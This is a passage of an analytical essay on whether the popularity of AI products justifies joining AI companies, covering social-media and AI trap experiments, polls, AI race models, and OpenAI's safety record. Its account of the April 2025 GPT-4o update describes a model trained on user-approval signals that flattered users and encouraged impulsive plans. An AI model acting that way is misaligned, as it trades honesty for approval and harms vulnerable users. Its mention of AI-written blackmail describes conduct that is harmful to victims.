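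The two answers differ because the first compares using TikTok with being without it while others have it, and the second compares using it with being on a campus where nobody has it. The difference between the two values measures the loss from being left out. Because the second value is negative, the difference is $55 + $24 = $79 over four weeks for TikTok, and $47 + $6 = $53 for Instagram. A standard survey would record the $55 as a benefit of TikTok, although the student mainly wants to avoid being left out, a loss that TikTok's popularity created.

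To check whether students simply disliked technology, the researchers also asked about smartphone maps, which people use for their own purposes. Only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. Among users who wished the social platforms did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

The experiment has weaknesses. Students are not typical of users in general, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) reported in their manuscript that only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers had also promised to carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey thought there was about a 45 per cent chance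 of this happening, though those who thought it more likely wanted the platform gone even more.

The answers were also not entirely consistent. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when asked in terms of money, but only 33 per cent said directly that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the average loss was only $6, and slightly under half of users put a negative value on the platform. The experiment is good evidence that a popular product can leave its average user worse off, but weaker evidence of the size of the loss.

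### Is AI a trap as well?

Nobody appears to have published a similar study that puts a price on everybody giving up chatbots together. The closest is an experiment on parents in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). According to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), the paper has since appeared in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

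The researchers recruited about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. They asked how much each would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for a teenager's education, and again used real money. Each parent answered four times, assuming that 20, 40, 60 and then 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area used AI. The average offer rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, so parents offered over 60 per cent more at 80 per cent use than at 20 per cent.

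The researchers also told some parents about a school experiment in which pupils with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on reasoning, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the others. However, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, compared with 44 per cent of the parents who had heard only about the benefits.

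Bursztyn and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to test whether parents took other people's use as a sign of quality. Higher use by other teenagers did not significantly change parents' opinion of the product or their support for a ban. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they still let their children use AI, about a fifth mentioned something like the fear of falling behind.

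This looks much like the social media trap, but the experiment doesn't establish that AI products leave families worse off. The parents paid nothing to say they preferred a ban, and they were choosing for their children. Schoolwork is also unusually competitive, since one pupil's higher mark can push another down the ranking. An adult who writes job applications with AI because every other applicant does may be in the same position. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe isn't in that position, and what she is doing is more like using smartphone maps. In the 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, over 80 per cent of users said they used AI to look for information. A trap probably explains some of the demand for AI, but no one knows how much.

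Where a trap does exist, the benefit version of the argument can become a reason not to join. A researcher who improves a homework tool also leaves pupils who don't use it further behind. More families would then subscribe, and the company would count them as evidence that it was doing good.

### What users say in polls

Opinion polls reach more kinds of people than these experiments, though respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 49 per cent said yes when asked whether they ever use AI chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The figure was 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was whether they had ever used one. Respondents to the 2026 survey were more likely to say that chatbots help than hurt their productivity, knowledge and creativity (Pew Research Center, *Americans more likely to say chatbots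 help rather than hurt their productivity*, 2026).

People are more pessimistic about AI's effects on society. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 per cent in April 2025, while 27 per cent expected more good than harm. For health care, 45 per cent expected more harm and 43 per cent expected more good.

AI use and worry about AI are also rising among some of the same people. In a March 2026 poll that Gizmodo (2026) covered, 57 per cent of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 56 per cent used it, up from 48 per cent in December. Even if all the non-users were worried, at least 13 per cent of respondents used AI despite thinking its risks outweighed its benefits, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

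In a YouGov poll of British adults in June 2026, 42 per cent said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and 22 per cent were undecided. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 55 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 would get rid of it. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, up to 84 per cent of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork by mid-2025, but a 2026 survey found their generation less excited about AI than it had been a year before.

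The British result does not prove that there is a trap. A student may want AI gone because she fears for her job or dislikes the companies, and she might answer differently if she had to give something up to abolish it. A direct question can also understate people's wish to be rid of a product, as it did among the TikTok users. The polls do show that millions of people find AI useful and still doubt that it is good for everyone. A company that cites its user numbers as evidence of public confidence is counting those people as supporters.

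### Costs to people outside the sale

Their doubts make sense, because a product can benefit its buyer and harm somebody else. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Neither the buyer's willingness to accept nor the seller's revenue includes it.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, discusses many such harms in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), an essay based on a talk to language-model researchers. He compares AI with a coal-fired power station. People who live beside the station complain about soot, and people far away worry about the climate. He thinks both groups are right and that AI likewise has present and future harms, which researchers should work on together.

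Higher electricity prices are one of the present harms. Power makes up less than 10 per cent of the cost of a data centre by most reports, so an AI company can afford to pay well above the usual rate. Its neighbours then have to match that rate, whether or not they use AI, and Carlini writes that some households' bills have already more than doubled.

Criminals can also use AI to harm people who don't use it. Ransomware used to lock a victim's files so that criminals could demand money. Carlini explains that ransomware with a language model can read every file, find evidence of an affair or a lie on a CV, and write a blackmail letter based on it, and that some recent malware has started to do this. He also discusses more speculative dangers, including models that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon and models that pursue harmful goals of their own. He isn't persuaded that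 such a model would kill everyone, but thinks people who dismiss the argument should have a better reason than that it sounds like science fiction.

He ends by answering his title question with "I don't know". He thinks language models have a really good chance of transforming society for the better, which is why he works on them, and he says he would quit if he thought the costs outweighed the benefits. He also warns readers that he stands to gain financially if the models succeed. Despite this incentive to say yes, he doesn't treat the products' popularity as an answer.

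Carlini does believe that some researchers have an obligation. He told his audience that they had made the problem and had to fix it. When a cryptographer at an earlier talk objected that cryptographers hadn't made it, he had no great counterargument. So the obligation comes from having helped to cause the harm, and an outsider doesn't acquire it when a product becomes popular. It is also an obligation to do safety work. Carlini doesn't want to be remembered like someone who spent the 1950s improving cigarettes. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the papers at the conference were about making language models better, and he wants some of those researchers to change subject.

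### Setting the benefits against a catastrophe

The following sum is purely illustrative. Suppose that a billion users each gain $100 a year from AI products, which makes $100 billion. Suppose also that these products bring a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is

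0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion a year,

and it cancels the gain exactly. The user base is enormous, and a risk of one in a thousand is enough to wipe out its benefit.

Both sides of the sum are open to dispute. The benefit figure of $100 may be much too low. The American average of $124.50 a month is nearly $1,500 a year, although the median is less than $140 a year and most of the world's users are poorer than Americans. If AI leads to the medical advances that Dario Amodei hopes for, such as the elimination of most cancer, even $1,500 will be far too low.

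But $100 may also be too high. Some of the gain may come from a trap, and people can misjudge what a product does for them. Some users became so attached to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, that they might have demanded a high price to give it up whether or not it was good for them. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the benefit also depends on what AI replaces. He describes an experiment in which fifteen minutes with a chatbot made people less lonely, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not. Talking to an anonymous stranger online worked about as well as the chatbot. So a chatbot conversation benefits someone who would otherwise have watched videos, but adds little if they would have talked to a person instead.

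The expected loss is even less certain, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a yearly chance. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the products are well worth having. If it is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 trillion, ten times the gain. Safety-minded researchers often think the risk is higher than 0.1 per cent, and sceptics think it is close to zero. The figure of $100 trillion is also oddly low as a price for human extinction, and many people reject setting such a price at all.

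A subtler problem with the 0.1 per cent is that the danger may come mainly from future systems that companies would build even if nobody used today's chatbots. In that case, the calculation should include only the risk that sales add by funding more powerful models or intensifying competition. Someone who thinks sales make little difference to the race can accept a high risk of catastrophe and still conclude that the products do more good than harm. But she can't also argue that sales give a careful company a great deal of influence over the race.

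### Measured benefits and forecast harms

A defender of the benefit version can reply that this comparison is unfair because people are gaining from AI now, and economists have measured the gains, whereas the worst harms are forecasts. The evidence doesn't rest only on what people say they would accept. Researchers who tracked browsing on the home computers of thousands of households estimate that ChatGPT made them 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at productive online tasks, according to Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*. People have also predicted disaster from machines before. Carlini quotes an 1863 letter to a newspaper that called for "war to the death" against them, and observes that life is now much better because of the machines its writer feared.

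The reply has some force, because it would be unreasonable to give a speculative harm full weight while ignoring the student who now understands her statistics course. But some of the harms are happening now too, such as higher electricity bills and AI-written blackmail. Harms that haven't happened yet can also count. A town that has never flooded may still be right to pay for a flood wall if the engineers have good reasons for their estimate of the risk. The defender can fairly ask whether forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on equally good reasons, and this is where she and the safety-minded researcher really disagree.

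The reply is less useful to a researcher choosing a job. The measured benefits come from existing models, and people will keep enjoying them whether or not she joins. Her work would affect later models, whose benefits and harms are both forecasts. She also can't assume that a more capable model will benefit each user more, because individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, although that may be noise.

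## Models and estimates: does one more careful participant lower the risk?

A researcher who doubts that AI products do more good than harm can still think she ought to help make them. She reasons that because customers want them, somebody will build ever more powerful systems, and it had better be people who worry about the danger. A thread in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, includes a blunt version of her premise, "AGI is coming whether you like it or not". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The person who replies "Nope" admits that a more powerful model is worth a great deal to its owner, but thinks the companies can go on only because most people don't know what the forum's users know.

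Even if AGI is certain to arrive, its timing and how well its makers prepare could still vary. If the risk were also fixed, careful people could not change it by joining. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that one more careful participant lowers the risk. Several groups of researchers have built models of AI races that bear on this claim.

### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's s affects the outcome. The AI succeeds with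 probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes the winner.

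Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because an organisation may know what resources it has without knowing how hard AI is to build. A team considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because the rival would have succeeded with probability s and the team would have minded by e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
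3. With n teams in the race, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. In that case the cut has only added to the danger, at an expected cost of ε/n.
4. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when s = μ/(en), or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, which means no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

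Extra teams raise the risk through step 3. Each team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own recklessness will probably not cause a disaster, but it gains as much as ever from cutting precautions. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, two teams take full precautions, three run a one-in-three risk of disaster, and five run a 60 per cent risk. Halving the five teams' enmity lowers their risk to 20 per cent.

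Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care. If every team knows every other team's capability too, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small, because a close rival puts it under pressure. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, again with enmity at 1 and μ at 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
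|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The pattern also has exceptions. Adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. Ignorance can also do harm. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites later work in which a team that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability, and other work in which a team that learns it is far behind lowers the risk by giving up.

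In the model, a new AI company is one more team, however good its founders' intentions. If they want to win as much as their rivals do, they will choose the same level of safety, and in most cases their entry will lower that level.

The model gives less reason to avoid joining a company that already exists, because the number of teams stays the same. Safety researchers could even do useful work there. If they halved the speed that every team loses by taking precautions, the effect in the formula would be the same as doubling μ, and the five ignorant teams' risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. But this calculation assumes that all the teams use the discovery, so it favours published research, some of which could be done at a university.

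### What happens when one competitor is more careful

All the teams in the 2013 model have the same motives. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a competitor that believes it is safer than its rival. Two players decide whether to launch AGI. In the simplest version, whoever launches first pays a cost, I. If the system is safe, that player wins the whole prize, V. If not, both players suffer a loss, D.

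Because D falls equally on both, it cancels out when a player compares launching first with letting an equally safe rival do so. A bigger disaster therefore does nothing to restrain them. Now suppose one player thinks its own system would be safe with probability p and its rival's with a lower probability, q. Its advantage from launching first is

pV − I + D(p − q).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". As an illustration, suppose that V = 50, I = 10, D = 1,000, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. The careful player can expect 45 − 10 − 100 = −65 if it launches and −200 if it lets its rival launch. So it launches even though it expects a loss, and a larger D would give it more reason to launch. If nobody launched, both players would get 0.

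The careful player's reasoning is sound if its rival is about to launch a less safe system. But the rival may also believe that its own system is the safer one, and they can't both be right. Tan also assumes that the rival will launch by default. This assumption is the inevitability claim, so the model shows how someone who believes the claim will behave but isn't evidence that the claim is true. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed what the first mover stands to gain.

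Danger can also restrain competitors after a race has started, if they can pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research raises the level of capability that is safe. In one possible equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits until safety or its rival catches up. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour this pacing. However, an equilibrium in which both firms race may still exist even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology.

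*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same set-up, in which pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities. This can be reconciled with the 2013 result about knowledge, because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once and can use what they know only to decide how much safety to give up. A firm that can watch its rival over time can also pause when the rival does.

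*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling a safety-focused entrant. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

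In this model, a careful firm can help by convincingly committing to move slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. A public project that puts safety before speed can also help, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments".

A careful private company has similar aims to the public project but has to earn money. Anthropic has committed to such large purchases that a rival may reasonably doubt its promise to take as long as safety requires. A new employee makes that promise more believable only if she can make it harder to break. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether rivals have copied careful companies, since no model can settle that.

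In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can take more precautions as well as move faster. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. For the revenue version of the argument from demand, this implies that money from customers might lower the risk in a race between three companies and raise it in a race between ten, although the model doesn't give the critical number for real companies.

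Careful people may also behave less carefully under pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and they responded to their opponent's last move. This gives some reason to doubt that a company would stay as careful if it fell from first place to third, although the participants were volunteers in a game, not company directors.

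Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may launch too early to get ahead of one another, particularly when their technologies are similar, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that much safety research consists of evaluating how dangerous a system is, and argues that the results lose much of their value if a developer in a race won't slow down.

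### Two estimates of one person's effect

None of these models contains a variable for a single employee, so people who argue about individual jobs have to guess.

Joe Rogero wrote in 2025 that several promising software engineers had asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and that he always says no. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe. He believes most of their safety work either helps them build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to. He guesses that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially, even if she resists the pressure to think like her colleagues.

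Rogero also considers the engineer who says someone less careful would otherwise take the job. He accepts that she might not speed up progress any more than her replacement would, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. But he doubts she would make the company much safer, and he thinks she is wrong to assume she has no better option in policy, where many officials are privately worried.

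A commenter accused Rogero of selective fatalism. He argued that if the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of building a safe superintelligence, a motivated person could raise that chance, and that raising it to 20.01 per cent would be an incredible accomplishment for one person.

He is right that a change this small would matter. With eight billion people alive, a change of one chance in 10,000 is equivalent in expectation to saving 800,000 of them. Rogero could agree that one researcher barely changes the odds, but if he thought the small change was an improvement, he would still have to admit that she ought to join. So the main disagreement is about whether her overall effect is good or bad.

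Still, the commenter gives no reason to think that one person has an effect as large as 0.01 percentage points. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees had that effect, together they would raise the chance of success by 53 points, from 20 to 73 per cent. An effect of 0.01 points therefore seems far too large for the average employee, though it might be right for a few dozen people whose research turns out to be unusually important.

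Another commenter replied that the estimate leaves out the harm of speeding up AI. Suppose that researchers at non-profit organisations would have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. If someone raises a company's chance by 0.01 points but also speeds up AI enough to lower the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points, she has done no net good.

He didn't show his working, but the figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and success by either is enough. The company's success matters only if the non-profits fail, which happens 20 per cent of the time, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points. The non-profits' success matters only if the company fails, which happens 80 per cent of the time, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002 points. A fall in the non-profits' chance of success therefore cancels a rise four times as large in the company's.

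The weak point is the assumption that success by either a company or a non-profit is enough. If a company builds a superintelligence and fails to make it safe, a non-profit may not get the chance to announce its solution. The first commenter objected to the numbers, saying that anyone could invent probabilities that made joining harmful, but that realistic ones wouldn't. He thought Rogero's case really rested on a controversial belief that companies will fail where non-profits can succeed. This is a fair description of the dispute. People who think that making AI safe will look like ordinary machine-learning work on the latest models will want careful researchers at the companies building them, while people who think it needs a slow theoretical breakthrough will mostly want more time.

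### Who does the work if careful people stay away?

The strongest case for joining is that if everybody who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the companies will hire people who don't worry. This argument doesn't require one researcher to achieve very much. Another LessWrong commenter called such hiring the first-order effect of telling concerned people to stay away, and thought any slowing of progress was a smaller, second-order effect.

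A hypothetical company illustrates his point. It employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom worry about catastrophe. All 300 leave, and the company replaces them with people who are nearly as good, 30 of whom share the worry. Progress slows by perhaps a week or two that year, but the share of researchers who might object to a dangerous launch falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

A commenter on Remmelt's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) explains why the share might matter. He says colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company will take the idea that AI could kill everyone more seriously if some people there argue for it persuasively. He would even recommend capabilities jobs to worried people, because they may see developments that a safety team doesn't, and because managers can't dismiss an engineer's fears as easily as those of someone hired to worry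 about safety.

I think most safety-minded researchers would say that goes too far, because convergence works in both directions. A worried engineer may become less worried if she spends her days making models more capable, works with pleasant colleagues and owns valuable shares.

The example of the invented company should also account for how much influence each worried employee has, since 300 juniors may have less say over a launch than three directors.

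Remmelt objects for a different reason. He wants the whole AI safety community to stop endorsing the companies, and says he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. Admirable employees make a company look respectable, so outsiders may worry less about it than they should. He may be right, but this is a large gamble, because if outsiders don't react, the companies will have lost their most careful staff with no benefit.

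### Safety research helps to sell the product

Remmelt also argues that safety research at these companies is part of the business. Methods for inspecting and controlling a model help engineers turn it into a product customers will buy. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure the public. Even a study of a dangerous ability can give somebody the idea of building it.

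The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want. Rogero points out that it was also a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. Customers don't want an assistant that insults them or ignores their instructions, so making the model safer also improved the product.

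The research can help sell a product without being harmful, just as better brakes help sell cars. But better brakes also let people drive faster, so a researcher who counts only the accidents she prevents will overestimate her contribution. She is also easier to replace if her work makes a model more reliable, because a company has commercial reasons to pay for that work anyway. It has little reason to pay for a test whose most likely result is a delayed launch, so she should look for work of that kind if she wants to add something the market wouldn't otherwise supply.

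### A worked example

The commenter who recommended joining a company added that finding funding for safety research elsewhere would probably be even better. An illustrative calculation shows how both remarks can be true. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the chance that advanced AI turns out well, after accounting for what someone else would have done in the same job.

| Effect | Change in the chance of a good outcome |
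|---|---|
| Her safety work at the company | +0.010 |
| The speed-up she causes | −0.004 |
| Joining, overall | +0.006 |
| Her best outside job | +0.008 |
| Joining instead of taking the outside job | −0.002 |

One could estimate the speed-up figure by assuming, as in the earlier example, that she brings a dangerous system forward by nearly nine hours. If an extra year of preparation would raise the chance of a good outcome by four percentage points, losing nine hours would lower it by about 0.004 percentage points.

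In this example, joining does good but is still the wrong choice. A researcher who compares joining only with doing nothing will see a gain of 0.006 and may accept the job without noticing that she has given up 0.008.

The table doesn't include the number of users. If ChatGPT's weekly users doubled and nothing else changed, the answer would still be −0.002. More users matter only if they change one of the entries. They might bring in revenue that gives a careful company more influence, so that her safety work adds 0.013 instead of 0.010. But the revenue might also pay for faster development and raise the harm from the speed-up to 0.005. Joining would then be worth 0.008, the same as the outside job. A famous company also attracts better applicants, and if her replacement would be nearly as good as she is, the first entry shrinks.

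Nobody can estimate these quantities to three decimal places. If she could easily be wrong by 0.005 about any of them, she can't use a difference of 0.002 to decide which job to take. The calculation is still useful for checking arguments, because anyone who cites the size of the market should be able to say which quantity it changes and in which direction.

### Tallinn, Dai and an invitation to invest

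Investors faced the same choice before most researchers did, and two of them discussed it on LessWrong in 2025. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donates to AI safety, had accepted.

Tallinn says critics often ask why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. His policy is roughly to invest and spend the proceeds on safety. He defends it by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors, perhaps on better terms. His giving also grows with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed most if AI progresses quickly, which is when his investments do best. He acknowledges that he can't spend shares he can't sell. If a catastrophe were very close,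 the money might arrive too late.

Dai was less concerned with the money than with what investing would signal. He didn't want to suggest that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited people from communities that worry about AI, and he thought it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also didn't want to become biased in the company's favour.

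Another commenter agreed with Dai, arguing that early investors are harder to replace than later ones and that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it. Tallinn thought it plausible that such investors had helped with recruitment, but wasn't sure. He admitted that signalling endorsement had made him hesitate, but said a world in which he had declined to invest didn't look obviously better.

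The endorsement is the more serious problem, because a company can replace an investor's money more easily than his reputation. Likewise, it can replace a researcher's code more easily than the effect her joining has on applicants who trust her.

Tallinn conceded a point that Dai hadn't made. He said the criticism of his policy was fair under functional decision theory, a theory in which a person chooses for everyone who reasons as she does. He used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people in a similar position rather than single acts. One safety-minded investor may be replaceable, but if all of them had refused, Anthropic might have started with less goodwill and fewer good applicants.

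Dai declined the support. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspected that the group whose decisions match one person's is tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes", because people differ in their attitudes to risk, moral views and judgement of others.

If Dai is right, a researcher should estimate only the effects of her own decision, but if Tallinn is right, she should imagine several hundred people like her making the same choice. The answer may be the same either way, because multiplying the gain, the speed-up and the value of the outside jobs by the same number doesn't change their order. The answer changes when a group can do something that its members can't do one at a time. For example, several hundred careful researchers might be enough to stop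 a reckless launch, but also to start a new competitor.

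## The companies' record: what safety staff changed and what customers pushed for

Two versions of the argument from demand are partly claims about history. The multiplier version depends on a company with a vast user base acting on its safety staff's advice. According to the revenue version, sales make it easier for a careful company to stay careful and to get its rivals to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold chatbots since 2023, long enough to have faced several decisions in which safety conflicted with customer demand or pressure from competitors.

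These decisions are hard to interpret because each happened only once. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in April 2025 if it had had a tenth as many users. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves or from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and both may want to make their own conduct look good.

### Users who liked being flattered

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

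OpenAI described the cause more fully a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model answers many prompts, and a set of reward signals scores each answer. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it, so the model's behaviour depends on each signal's weight. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

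OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because the users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year. The article reports that users who had the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI had begun tracking return rates in 2023, and they had become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version flattered users too much and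 pushed too hard to keep them talking.

The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review, in which case the people who understood the problem best had little say in the decision.

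Users then helped correct the mistake by posting examples of absurd praise, including a reply that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on the Monday after the release. But that version was sycophantic too, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had more or less admitted. The company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Public ridicule is a good way to catch a chatbot that praises everything, but people may simply enjoy one that agrees with them slightly too often.

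Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

Safety staff did make a difference afterwards. OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as sycophancy even if user tests looked good. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation.

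This is good evidence for the multiplier version. OpenAI's safety team estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but if better answers helped only one in a hundred, they helped 5,600 people. However, OpenAI had released the April update to the same user base after setting aside its testers' doubts, so having many users doesn't mean the company will take its safety staff's advice.

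### Why GPT-4o came back

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Software developer Simon Willison noted that ordinary accounts lost the older models as soon as they received the new one. Users protested, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Sam Altman responded that GPT-4o would return for subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 12 August all paying users could choose it again. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

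Some protesters had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less validating, so part of the protest was against a safety improvement. It isn't publicly known whether the safety staff argued against bringing GPT-4o back.

In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. The same month Altman said OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks enough to let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

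OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). People who knew about the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason, that OpenAI had found it hard to limit the harm the model did (reprinted in Mint as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*). Lawyers for people suing the company credited their lawsuits, 13 of which a judge had just combined.

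The 0.1 per cent figure that OpenAI cited is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had limited GPT-4o to people who paid at least $20 a month and made them pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Those who did use it were devoted to it. One man told the newspaper that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions on its behalf.

No one outside OpenAI can say how much each reason mattered, but falling demand probably affected when the company withdrew the model. In October Altman said publicly that the model was harming some users, and in the same session he promised to keep it available for now. OpenAI withdrew it about three and a half months later, when the danger had been known for some time and the withdrawal would upset far fewer customers.

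### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that, according to about half a dozen people, the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

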